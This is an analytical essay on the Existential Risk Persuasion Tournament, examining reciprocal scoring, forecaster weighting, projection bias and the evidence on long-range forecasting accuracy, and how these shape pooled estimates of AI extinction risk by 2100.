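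The forecasts of total deaths are easier to check. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, and the median forecaster gave only a 5% chance that deaths would exceed 300,000, but the count had nearly reached 317,000 by the end of September. Anyone who predicted 300,000 deaths in 2021 would have been far more accurate than the typical forecaster but would have had a worse reciprocal score.

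### Two numbers from each participant

XPT participants entered their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's forecasts, whereas the 2021 design combines the two tasks. In their 2022 proposal, Tetlock, Karger and Pavel Atanasov call this approach "shadowing", in which every question about the world is paired with a question about other people's forecasts. The organizer can resolve the second question almost immediately.

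Separating participants' own forecasts from their predictions of others' forecasts removes the pressure to conform. A participant who believes that AI has a 30% chance of causing extinction can enter 30%, predict that the superforecasters will say 0.4%, and get an excellent reciprocal score. But the reciprocal payment also no longer gives participants a direct reason to think hard about their own forecasts. Someone could predict the other participants' forecasts perfectly and still enter a careless number for the event itself.

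The Forecasting Research Institute also tied part of the money to explanations, exploring bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted others accurately. It said it was testing these two measures as possible early signs of reliable long-range forecasts. By contrast, *the extinction tournament*, Astral Codex Ten's post about the XPT, describes reciprocal scoring as validated in past experiments. The 2021 experiment did support the incentive, but in a version where a single number served as both a participant's own forecast and their prediction of others' forecasts.

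### Expected bias, private information, laziness and cheating

Karger and colleagues discuss four reasons why forecasters might not submit what they believe. After the COVID-19 study, they surveyed the forecasters anonymously. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, with an average difference of about 15% between what they reported and what they believed.

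A forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic about pandemics has a reason to submit a risk estimate lower than her own. The 2021 paper's remedy is to recruit people with such good records that assuming they are biased doesn't improve a forecaster's score. Tetlock and his co-authors add that forecasters must not be able to rely on a stereotype of the other team instead of thinking hard, and that it is critical for the teams not to know each other's starting views.

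The XPT could not meet that condition because it asked about two groups with different reputations, and anyone could look up what AI researchers had said in earlier surveys. Participants entered their own forecasts separately, so they didn't need to distort them. But they could predict the experts' median well by remembering a survey, without having thought much about AI.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage forecasters from using private information. Someone who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if she expects the other team to miss it. To reduce this problem, the authors recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

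This calculation is too optimistic, because one person's discovery doesn't move a median. On average five of the 50 would find the article, and they would have to persuade about 20 colleagues to move the median. XPT teams seem to have had about a dozen members, and in a team that small the chance that everyone misses the article rises to 28%. Since persuasion mostly failed in the XPT, a participant with a strong new argument about AI should have predicted that it would have little effect on the medians.

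The authors suggest discouraging laziness by recruiting people who care about their reputations, requiring visible contributions to discussions, and awarding prizes for good explanations. The XPT did most of this, but many experts dropped out, which shows that effort was uneven.

These measures also don't stop forecasters from using forecasts they have already seen to predict other people's. In the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 respondents said they had treated their own team's median as a good proxy for the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. XPT participants saw their teammates' forecasts from the second stage on, and other teams' forecasts in the fourth. If they could revise their predictions after that, the best way to improve a reciprocal score was to read other people's numbers carefully, so the score would partly measure who stayed until the end and paid attention.

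Cheating is the least serious of these problems for the XPT. Two friends on different teams could agree on their answers in advance, so the authors recommend anonymity, monitoring and more than two teams. The XPT had many teams and mostly anonymous usernames, and a pair of friends could hardly have changed the median of 88 superforecasters.

### Are people with high scores more accurate?

The 2021 experiment supports the claim that the reciprocal incentive makes people forecast about as well as an accuracy incentive does. Weighting forecasters by reciprocal score relies on a different claim, that the individuals with the best reciprocal scores are the most accurate. The first claim could be true without the second, because the incentive could improve forecasts across the whole group even if reciprocal scores were a poor guide to which individuals are most accurate.

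There is less direct evidence for the second claim. The 2021 paper compares groups and gives no correlation between individuals' reciprocal scores and their accuracy. Tetlock and his co-authors write that it showed the two measures to be highly correlated, at least in the short run, but equal average accuracy in two groups doesn't show that the measures are correlated across individuals. Their most relevant support is a footnote citing work by Atanasov and Himmelstein as showing that measures of this kind give strong signals of forecasting talent. The footnote doesn't quantify the signal, though, and an analyst would need its size to decide how unequal the weights should be.

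Even a high correlation in the 2021 experiment would have been hard to interpret. The superforecasters were more accurate than the public, so people whose forecasts were close to theirs would tend to be close to the truth. The correlation would mostly reflect how accurate the panel was, and nobody knows how accurate the XPT's medians are on extinction.

Some algebra shows when the two measures should agree, if each person submits a single number. Let c be the crowd's forecast minus the outcome, and let d be the individual's forecast minus the crowd's. The individual's error is c + d, and the average squared error over many questions is

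> mean(c²) + mean(d²) + 2 × mean(c × d)

The term mean(c²) is the same for everyone who answered the same questions. The reciprocal score measures mean(d²), the typical distance from the crowd. The remaining term depends on the direction in which a person differs from the crowd, and it is negative for people who tend to differ towards the truth. The reciprocal score identifies forecasters whose answers are erratic, and if the remaining term is the same for everyone, it ranks people exactly as accuracy would, even when the crowd is badly wrong.

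But the score can't identify forecasters who correct the crowd's mistakes, and these are the most valuable members of a pool. Budescu and Chen's contribution weights favored such people. In the XPT, both groups misjudged carbon capture and AI benchmarks, and many of the people who disagreed with the crowd on those questions were right to do so.

Reciprocal scores have the advantage of depending less on luck than accuracy scores do. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 50%. The worse forecaster gets the better Brier score if the event happens, which is 30% of the time. Over 38 independent questions like this, the worse forecaster would still have the better total score about 8% of the time. But if the crowd also says 30%, comparing both forecasts with the crowd's identifies the better forecaster from a single question. So when the crowd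 is roughly right, a few reciprocal questions can reveal as much about forecasters as many outcomes can.

In the XPT the connection to accuracy is less direct, because the reciprocal score depends on a person's prediction about others, not on their own forecast. The scoring formula doesn't guarantee that someone who predicts opinions well also predicts events well. Such people may know more of the arguments or be less attached to their own views, but they may also just know the community well. We would need data to tell which of these matters most.

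### How to measure a miss on a tiny probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement defines reciprocal forecasts as "predictions of the predictions of other participants". To score them, an analyst still has to choose which questions to use, which groups' forecasts to compare them with, and how to measure the distance between the two. For probabilities as small as those for extinction, the choice of distance measure can reverse the ranking of participants.

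The table shows the error in each of five possible predictions of the superforecasters' median forecast for AI extinction by 2100, which was 0.38%.

| Predicted median | Distance in percentage points | Wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.37 | 38 |
| 0.1% | 0.28 | 3.8 |
| 1% | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 2.62 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 9.62 | 26 |

The prediction of 0.01% is the second best of the five when distance is measured in percentage points, but the worst when it is measured by ratio, as on a logarithmic scale. If the analyst squares the distances in percentage points, a prediction of 10% counts as nearly 700 times worse than one of 0.01%.

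A score in percentage points favors people who expect low numbers. A forecaster can underestimate a median of 0.38% by at most 0.38 points but can easily overestimate it by 5 or 10. Extinction questions would also hardly affect a score that averages them with questions whose medians are around 30%, because an ordinary error on one of those is larger than the superforecaster median for extinction. A logarithmic scale treats underestimates and overestimates alike, though predictions of exactly 0% cause the same problem as in the log-odds pool.

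This matters more because people often assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues report in their peer-reviewed account of the XPT that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. These overestimates worsened their reciprocal scores on those questions, especially if FRI measured the errors in percentage points.

If the reciprocal score includes the AI extinction question, a participant's beliefs about AI influence both their forecast and the weight it receives. An analyst could weaken this connection by scoring participants only on non-AI questions, such as those about pandemics and nuclear war. Some connection would remain, because participants' forecasts of the different risks were correlated.

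### A silver standard

Tetlock, Karger and Atanasov call accuracy on resolved questions the gold standard and reciprocal scores, which measure how well someone predicts other people's forecasts, a silver standard. They argue for using reciprocal scores because accuracy can't be measured on many important questions. An organizer can score predictions of other people's forecasts on almost any subject, including which policies would work or which explanations are convincing. Forecasters also learn within days how well they did, which gives them a chance to improve.

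They recommend treating such scores warily and trusting them only if they prove useful in three ways:

- They reduce noise, meaning random differences between forecasters or erratic changes over time.
- They reduce bias, meaning systematic errors in one direction.
- They help to predict objective indicators of the truth.

The authors warn that teams can agree and still be wrong if they share a misconception, so reducing random differences between them would not by itself ensure accuracy.

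The XPT offers little evidence of reduced bias. The superforecasters' and AI experts' medians still differed about eightfold at the end, so at least one is probably far from the truth. Even a perfect understanding of the other group's position would have given participants no reason to move towards it.

Now that 38 of the questions have outcomes, an analyst could test whether reciprocal scores predict anything objective by correlating them with participants' early accuracy. Luck would weaken the observed correlation. If the accuracy score has a reliability of 0.5 and the reciprocal score has a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 between the two skills would appear as about 0.32, which a test on 169 people would almost certainly detect. A true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.13, and the same test would detect it only about 37% of the time.

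The analyst should also check whether effort explains the result. Someone who spent many hours on the tournament would probably research the questions better and learn more about the other participants' views, and so do well on both scores. Comparing people who spent similar amounts of time would show whether those who are better at predicting others are still more accurate. If they aren't, hours worked might be an equally good weight.

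## Weighting by reciprocal score

In both groups, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts thought AI extinction less likely. Giving them more weight therefore lowers the pooled forecast, whereas weighting by early accuracy leaves it roughly unchanged. The size of the drop depends on how steeply the weights rise with the score, and much of the drop may come from how the score treats people with unusual opinions.

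### The top fifth of each group

Hadshar compares all the forecasters in each group with the group's top fifth by reciprocal score, which consisted of 16 superforecasters and five AI experts. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the whole group, then for its top fifth. "Catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The last column is calculated as an equal-weight log-odds pool of the medians in the other two.

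| AI risk | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Pool of the two medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% → 0.001% | 0.35% → 0.03% | 0.059% → 0.0055% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% → 0.46% | 5% → 0.5% | 1.9% → 0.48% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% → 1.82% | 12% → 3% | 5.2% → 2.3% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% → 0.0001% | 0.02% → 0.0003% | 0.0014% → 0.00017% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% → 0.002% | 1.1% → 0.08% | 0.18% → 0.013% |
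| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% → 0.088% | 3% → 0.24% | 1.07% → 0.15% |

The top scorers' median is lower than the full group's in every case except the superforecasters' forecast of extinction by 2030, where the two are the same. The drop is much larger for experts than for superforecasters on most questions, so the top scorers in the two groups also disagree less with each other. For extinction by 2100, the experts' median is 2.7 times the superforecasters' among top scorers, compared with 7.9 times among everyone.

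Hadshar points out that the top experts' medians are all closer to those of all superforecasters than to those of their fellow experts. But they aren't always lower than the superforecasters' medians. Hadshar lists three exceptions and misses a fourth, catastrophe by 2030, where the median was 0.03% for the top experts and 0.01% for all superforecasters.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, not just AI. So weighting by the score partly favors people who expect fewer disasters in general, and it would be a mistake to explain their lower AI forecasts only by what they know about AI.

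### From 1.07% to 0.15%, or to 0.5%

For AI extinction by 2100, keeping only the top fifth of forecasters by reciprocal score divides the superforecasters' median by 4.3 and the experts' by 12.5. The equal-weight log-odds pool falls from the reference value of 1.07% to about 0.15%, well below the median of 0.38% for all superforecasters. The estimate also falls under other pooling rules, from 1.69% to 0.16% for the arithmetic mean of the two medians and from 0.64% to 0.11% for the pool weighted by headcount.

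Keeping only the top fifth is even more severe than keeping the top quarter, and it gives the weights a coefficient of variation of 2. Few people who wanted to reward skill at predicting others would deliberately weight forecasters that unequally.

The effect of gentler weights can be estimated from the top-fifth medians. If scores and log-odds forecasts are jointly normal within each group, with correlation r and a forecast standard deviation of s, the top fifth's average forecast differs from the group's by 1.40rs. Weights that rise steadily with the score and have a coefficient of variation of 0.5 shift the average by 0.5rs, so they move the pool 36% as far in log-odds, whatever the values of r and s.

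| Weights within each group | Pooled forecast of AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Equal | 1.07% |
| Rising steadily with the score, coefficient of variation 0.5 | 0.53% |
| Proportional to rank, with the lowest scorer counting once, the next twice, and so on | 0.48% |
| Top fifth only | 0.15% |

Graded weights would thus roughly halve the pooled forecast and leave it between the two groups' medians. With a standard deviation of 3, as in the earlier examples, the top-fifth medians imply that score and forecast correlate at about −0.35 among superforecasters and −0.6 among experts. The experts' correlation looks implausibly strong and is probably an overestimate, since it comes from five people.

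### Five experts are very few

The experts' figure of 0.24% is the median of five forecasts, so it is one person's forecast. Suppose the five experts were a random sample from a large population of AI experts who are good at predicting others' forecasts. Each forecast would have an even chance of being above that population's median, so the chance that all five are above it is 1 in 32, and the chance that all five are below it is the same. The range from the lowest forecast to the highest would therefore contain the population's median only about 94% of the time. A conventional 95% interval would require an assumption about how the forecasts are distributed.

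The range is also likely to be very wide. If the forecasts' log-odds have a standard deviation of 3, the highest of five typically has about a thousand times the odds of the lowest. A range of that width centered on 0.24% would run from 0.007% to 7%, which includes the full group's 3%.

The 16 superforecasters give a better estimate, but it is still imprecise. The interval from the fourth lowest forecast to the fourth highest covers the true median 98% of the time. Under the same assumption about spread, this interval would typically run from about 0.01% to 0.9%, which puts the full group's 0.38% well inside it.

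A reader of FRI's announcement noted that a median's uncertainty depends on how closely forecasts cluster around the middle and shrinks with the square root of the number of people. By this rule, going from 29 experts to five makes the interval about 2.4 times as wide in log-odds. The reader also observed that people round their answers, which creates clusters and narrows the interval. This may apply to a large group, but five people are too few to form much of a cluster.

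Combining the two groups gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.9% for the top-fifth pool, if forecasts within the top fifths vary as much as I have assumed for everyone. So the top fifth of a much larger tournament might well have given a pooled forecast close to the reference value.

But luck probably doesn't explain the direction of the change. If 16 superforecasters and five experts were drawn at random from the participants, the pool would fall this far only about 1% of the time with a standard deviation of 3, or 4% with a standard deviation of 4. Hadshar also reports that higher scores were correlated with lower estimates throughout each group, which is better evidence because it uses everyone. The six rows of the table add less evidence than they seem to, since the same 21 people supplied all the top-fifth medians.

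It seems safe to say that people who predicted other forecasters well gave lower forecasts of AI extinction, but it is unclear whether their typical forecast was a third of everyone else's or a tenth.

### Superforecasters knew one another better

Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts, but Hadshar explains that this was entirely because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have scored better because they knew each other's habits.

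Superforecasters and experts tied at predicting experts, although experts should have been more familiar with their own group's views. If they were, superforecasters had to be better at predicting people in general to match them. But the experts came from nuclear policy, biology and AI, and may not have known one another's views any better than an outsider would. In that case the two groups were equally skilled, and familiarity accounts for the superforecasters' entire lead.

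An analyst who weighted all 117 people by a single score, without first fixing how much each group counts, would give extra weight to superforecasters, but this would have little effect on the pooled forecast. Even if each superforecaster counted 50% more than each expert, the headcount pool would fall only from 0.64% to 0.55%. The large changes in the table come from differences within the groups.

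Familiarity could also affect scores within a group. A superforecaster with many friends among the other superforecasters would predict them well and might share their opinions, for reasons unrelated to judgment. One remedy is to score superforecasters only on their predictions of experts, and experts only on their predictions of superforecasters. Forecasters would then have to understand people unlike themselves to score well, and would gain no advantage from knowing their own group.

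### When people assume that others agree with them

A more serious worry is that the score is circular. People tend to project their own opinions onto others. Someone who does this will predict the group accurately if their opinion is typical and badly if it isn't. Weighting by the score then gives more influence to typical opinions, whether or not the people who hold them have any skill.

The effect depends on how the analyst measures errors. The table shows hypothetical forecasters who project completely, meaning each predicts that both groups' medians for AI extinction by 2100 will equal their own forecast. The actual medians are 0.38% and 3%. The table combines each person's two errors by taking the square root of the average squared error.

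| Own forecast, also used as both predictions | Typical error on a log scale | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | factor of 120 | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | factor of 13 | 2.1 |
| 0.38% | factor of 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 1% | factor of 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 3% | factor of 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 10% | factor of 12 | 8.4 |
| 30% | factor of 33 | 28 |

On a log scale, the best-scoring forecast is the geometric mean of the two medians, about 1.07%, and scores get worse with distance from it. Weighting by such a score would move the experts' forecast down towards 1% and the superforecasters' forecast up towards it. The top superforecasters had a median of 0.088%, so projection on a log scale cannot explain their forecasts.

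If error is measured in percentage points, the best-scoring forecast is still between the medians, at 1.69%, but the penalty for very low forecasts is almost zero. Someone who forecasts 0.01% does nearly as well as someone who forecasts 0.38%, and four times better than someone who forecasts 10%. This score mainly penalizes people with high forecasts. The rest get similar scores on this question, so their ranking depends mostly on other questions.

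Hadshar's overview describes the XPT's score in words but gives no formula for the distance. Karger and colleagues (2021) suggest a prize inversely proportional to the squared distance between a forecast and the other team's median. Applied to raw probabilities, that rule would behave like the percentage-point column. But FRI may have converted the answers to another scale before scoring them, so the percentage-point version is only a plausible guess.

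To estimate how much of the fall it could explain, suppose the score removes everyone who would have done better by predicting 0% for both groups, and the top fifth is drawn at random from the rest. With complete projection, this removes everyone whose own forecast is above 3.4%. If people instead predict a value midway, in log terms, between their own forecast and the true median, the cutoff is about 10%. If the log-odds of the forecasts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the median forecasts of the remaining people would be as follows.

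| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.38% | 3% | 1.07% |
| After removal, with halfway projection | 0.24% | 0.85% | 0.45% |
| After removal, with complete projection | 0.16% | 0.44% | 0.26% |
| Actual top fifth | 0.088% | 0.24% | 0.15% |

So projection could produce between 44% and 70% of the fall in log-odds even if the forecasters did not differ in skill. It could also produce the narrower gap between the groups, since complete projection leaves the experts' median at 2.8 times the superforecasters', almost exactly the ratio in Hadshar's figures.

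Projection doesn't quite explain why the top experts' median is below both targets. Even complete projection would put them at 0.44%, above the superforecasters' 0.38%, and that is an extreme assumption about people who had spent months reading each other's arguments. A median of five people is so uncertain that I wouldn't put much weight on the difference between 0.44% and 0.24%.

The catastrophe forecasts are a better reason to doubt this explanation. By the same reasoning, complete projection should have reduced the superforecasters' median for catastrophe by 2100 from 2.13% to about 0.8%, but the median fell only to 1.82%. Either the superforecasters projected much less than complete projection would require, or FRI measured errors differently, or something else lowered the extinction forecasts.

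### Good listeners and the last 5,000 people

People who read other participants' arguments carefully may have both predicted others' forecasts better and learned from the arguments. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median for 2100 gives 18% for all superforecasters and 5% for their top fifth. For AI experts, the figures are 25% and 8%. These ratios are rough because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. Still, they suggest that the top scorers differed from the other participants more on whether an AI disaster would kill almost everyone than on whether one would happen.

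Participants had concrete arguments to learn from on that subject. Hadshar quotes the teams' summaries of their discussions. One team wrote that perhaps the most common argument against AI extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 humans. Another pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. A third doubted that an AI would have any reason to hunt down people in remote places, since they would pose no threat to it. The usual reply was that advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has thought of.

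If the top scorers lowered their forecasts after reading such arguments, it would be reasonable to give them more weight. But few participants changed their minds during the tournament, so they may not have learned much. An analyst could check by comparing the top scorers' final forecasts with those from the first stage, before they had seen anyone else's. If their forecasts were already at 0.1% in June 2022, they can't have become skilled at predicting other people before arriving at that figure.

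### The worried overestimated other people's worry

Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. There are two ways to read this finding. One is that the proponents had poorer judgment. They had spent months in discussion with people who disagreed with them, and in the last stage they could see other teams' forecasts. Anyone who still thought the others were nearly as worried as they were had probably not been listening, and may also have dismissed the opposing arguments too quickly.

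Karger and colleagues lean this way, since the overestimates fit their view that participants searched for evidence to confirm what they already believed.

The other reading is that any minority would make this mistake. Suppose everyone projects halfway, as in the earlier example. A forecaster who puts AI extinction at 20% will predict a superforecaster median of 3%, eight times too high. An equally extreme skeptic, at 0.006%, will predict 0.047%, eight times too low. Both are equally biased, but the worried forecaster is off by 2.6 percentage points and the skeptic by 0.33. A researcher looking at the raw probabilities would notice the first error but could easily overlook the second.

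A certain amount of projection is even reasonable. One's own opinion is evidence about what similar people think. Let τ² be the variance of one's uncertainty about the group's median and σ² the variance of individual opinions around it, both in log-odds. Someone who knows only her own opinion should move her prediction this fraction of the way towards it:

> τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ = 1 and σ = 3, the weight on a forecaster's own opinion is 10%. If a superforecaster at 20% would otherwise have expected the others to forecast 0.38%, she should predict 0.58%. Once she has also seen the forecasts of twelve teammates, the weight on her own opinion should fall to τ²/(13τ² + σ²), less than 5%. Her own opinion is therefore less of an excuse for an overestimate as the tournament goes on. An eightfold overestimate by a worried forecaster would be a failure of judgment, but no more so than an underestimate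 by a skeptic by the same factor.

Whether strong proponents should get a lower weight depends on which reading is correct. If they overestimated others' forecasts because they reason badly, a lower weight is appropriate. If everyone projects their own views onto others and the proponents' opinions are further from the middle, a lower weight penalizes them for disagreeing, and would do so even if the true risk were 20%.

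I think the evidence favors a mixture of explanations, in which the proponents' unusual position accounts for much of the result. A fair test would hold opinions constant. Among people who put AI extinction at around 5%, for instance, some knew that most superforecasters were far lower and some didn't. If those who knew were also more accurate on the resolved questions, skill at predicting others would be a sign of judgment, whether or not one's own opinion is popular. *xpt-lib*, the code repository for the XPT report, includes anonymized files that identify the superforecasters and give each expert's specialty, so an analyst could also run the comparison within each group, but there may be only a handful of AI experts at any given level of worry.

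### FRI's case for giving high scorers more weight

Hadshar considers it plausible that forecasters with better reciprocal scores are more accurate in general. If they are, their forecasts deserve more weight, and they gave lower probabilities of extinction from AI. Hadshar cites evidence that better reciprocal scores go with greater accuracy over short periods, but says that nobody has shown this for long periods, that the method is too new to settle the matter, and that readers should use their own judgment.

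The practical argument for the score is that the alternatives are slow. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review ways to identify good forecasters when an organizer can't wait months for results or ask more than a hundred questions that resolve soon. They sort the measures into five categories, including past accuracy and skill at predicting others. The XPT fits the situation they describe well, since only 38 of its questions had resolved after nearly three years. An organizer who needs weights for a question about 2100 could reasonably use every kind of evidence available, including reciprocal scores.

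Early accuracy, however, had no clear link with views on long-run risk. If people who predicted others well gave lower extinction forecasts because they were better forecasters in general, people with high early accuracy should have given lower forecasts too. The conflict is mild if the two skills are only weakly related. Reciprocal scores had a correlation of −0.45 with AI forecasts and 0.3 with early accuracy, so the expected correlation between early accuracy and AI forecasts is only about −0.14, which could easily go undetected in a study of 169 people. The conflict would be greater if the two skills were strongly related. A correlation of 0.6 between them would imply −0.27, which FRI would probably have detected.

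Some successful forecasters are more worried about AI than the typical superforecaster. A commenter on FRI's announcement looked at the strongest performers in Astral Codex Ten's forecasting competitions. Two of them, the forecasting team Samotsvety and Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. Hadshar's overview gives a Metaculus forecast of 1.9% for AI reducing the population by more than 95% by 2100. That is five times the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, though extinction is a more extreme outcome. The commenter admits that the sample is tiny, that members of the same community influence one another, and that these cases may have stood out because they fit the commenter's own views. This is weak evidence against the idea that good forecasters generally converge on very low numbers.

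These points justify lowering the estimate somewhat, but not all the way to 0.15%. Someone who gives even odds to FRI's hypothesis that the score predicts long-range accuracy could average the reference pool's 1.07% with the 0.53% from graded weights, which gives about 0.8%. Even this adjustment is generous, because the 0.53% figure assumes that the whole difference between high and low scorers is due to skill and none to projection.

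## Whether either skill carries over to forecasts for 2100

Weighting by skill improves a forecast of AI extinction only if people who score well on other questions are also more likely to be right about this one. For early accuracy, that requires four things:

- Skill is stable, so people who are ahead in one period stay ahead in the next.
- It transfers between subjects.
- It survives a horizon of 78 years.
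- It extends to events that have never happened.

Reciprocal scores need a further link, from predicting opinions to predicting events, for which there is little direct evidence.

If forecasters keep only a fraction of their measured advantage when they forecast for 2100, the analyst should shrink the differences between their weights to that fraction, which shrinks the shift in the pooled forecast to the same fraction. In the earlier estimate, weights that rose steadily with the reciprocal score lowered the pooled forecast from 1.07% to 0.53%. The table shows how much of that drop remains if each of the four links preserves the same share of the advantage. The shares are invented because nobody has measured them.

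| Share preserved by each link | Share left after all four | Pooled forecast of AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.53% |
| 90% | 66% | 0.68% |
| 70% | 24% | 0.91% |
| 50% | 6% | 1.03% |

Weights based on early accuracy leave the pool near 1.07% in every row.

### Stability over months

There is good evidence that forecasting accuracy is stable over time. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* includes a test on 326 volunteers who forecast geopolitical events in 2018. The researchers scored each volunteer separately on the 94 questions that resolved first and the 94 that resolved later. The two scores correlated at 0.36 to 0.40, depending on the scoring method. This is stronger evidence of stability than it may seem, because the volunteers answered only 14 questions each on average, and luck has a large effect on scores based on so few questions.

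An earlier tournament supports the same conclusion. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years. Later researchers cite their work as evidence that forecasting skill is fairly stable. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) summarize the research as showing that past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy.

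Short track records are less useful, though. In the 2018 data, until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted their later accuracy better than their measured ability did. The XPT has 38 outcomes, so weighting participants by effort might work as well as weighting them by early accuracy. In a second season with paid participants, whose effort varied less, measured ability predicted better from the start.

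All of this evidence covers months or a few years. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, organizers looking for top forecasters usually track forecasters for six to nine months and then pick the best 2%. The XPT's extinction question covers a period more than 100 times as long as that tracking period.

### From one subject to another

AI Impacts' *Forecasting methodology* lists past performance "in the same broad domain" first among the factors associated with success in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the first superforecasters. A domain can be narrow. Many of the economists in Budescu and Chen's study improved the crowd's forecasts of inflation or of growth, but not of both. In the XPT, the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI benchmarks and worse on climate technology.

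The 2018 paper left open whether its results would hold outside geopolitics. Its guess was that past performance might be even more informative where forecasters know the subject well. That would favor scoring the AI experts on AI questions, but questions about benchmarks leave out much of what the two camps disagree about.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

The best evidence on long-range forecasts comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and educated generalists to estimate the probability of various changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

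In both years, forecasters judged whether each of 21 states or groups would declare itself a nuclear power. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Subject | Changes within 25 years | Specialists' average Brier score | Generalists' average Brier score | Growth in error per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 of 42 | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
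| Borders and secession | 9 of 40 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Specialists were clearly more accurate than generalists on proliferation but not on borders. On borders, where specialists had no early lead, accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period grew longer. Tetlock and colleagues see this as a sign that people who are more accurate in the short run lose accuracy more slowly.

The evidence from the 1988 and 1997 forecasts is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four proliferation specialists. In 1997, 34 took part, including 11 specialists in proliferation and nine in borders. The five nuclear changes involved only three countries: India, counted once, and Pakistan and North Korea, each counted twice, once for each year's forecasts. The statistical test treated 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations, which makes the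 result look more certain than it is.

The horizons also overlap. Anyone who forecast in 1997 that Pakistan would conduct its 1998 nuclear tests got credit for a correct prediction at 5, 10 and 25 years, so part of the specialists' lead at 25 years is the lead they already had at 5.

Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated the trends and estimated that after just over 50 years, forecasts about borders would be no better than always saying 50%, while proliferation specialists would still beat that rule after 100 years. But the 50% rule is very easy to beat when events are rare. With changes in 12% of cases, someone who always said 0% would get a better score (0.12) than someone who always said 50% (0.25).

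With enough forecasters, an algorithm that tries to combine people's separate knowledge gave the best 5- and 10-year forecasts, but a simple average did slightly better at 25 years. The researchers suggest that forecasters may disagree over the shorter periods because they have different specialized knowledge, while random error accounts for more of their disagreement at 25 years. If so, the longer the horizon, the harder it is to improve on a simple average by weighting forecasters unequally.

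The study's answer scale was also too coarse for forecasts of AI extinction. Participants had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, rounding anything below 5% to zero, and 65% of their answers were zero. Both XPT medians for extinction by 2100 would be zero on that scale, so the study can't show whether anyone can tell a risk of 0.38% from one of 3%.

### Forecasting websites

Larger collections of forecasts exist, but they cover shorter periods. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the blogger niplav, analyzed about 45,000 forecasts each from the websites Metaculus and PredictionBook, made between a day and ten years before the outcome. The correlation between how far ahead a forecast was made and its Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook.

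On any one question, forecasts were generally less accurate the earlier people made them. The overall correlation between distance and accuracy is still near zero, partly because forecasts were more accurate on questions with distant deadlines, which may have been easier. A five-year question about a far-fetched event usually resolves "no", so anyone who said 3% usually scores very well, while a close election is hard for everyone to predict even a week ahead.

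niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance. The answers ranged from less than a day to more than 10²⁰ years, depending on the curve and the comparison, so the data can't settle the matter. They also say nothing about whether the same people stay ahead at longer range. For Metaculus, niplav had only the site's combined forecasts, not those of individuals.

Old predictions can't easily supply the missing evidence. Open Philanthropy explains that historical long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, and that even a precise one may be about something nobody measures anymore.

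### Events without precedent

The last step in the argument, that either skill carries over to forecasts for 2100, is the weakest. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments that made superforecasters famous used questions about events that seemed between 10% and 90% likely in advance. They expect the benefits of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and they say that nobody had tested superforecasters on extreme risks.

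Their rough figures for skill show why rarity matters. If forecasters flag as likely half of the events that go on to happen, superforecasters also flag 16% of those that don't, and regular forecasters flag 31%. A superforecaster's flag therefore multiplies the odds of an event by about 3.1, and a regular forecaster's by about 1.6. For an event that starts at 50%, this raises the probability to 76% and 62% respectively. For one that starts at 0.4%, it raises the probability to only 1.2% and 0.6%, even if skill carries over completely. The starting probability matters far more than the forecaster's skill, and there is no historical record of AI extinction to base it on.

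The 1997 participants also forecast nuclear war, meaning the use of at least one nuclear weapon in combat. These are the average answers.

| Years ahead | Proliferation specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

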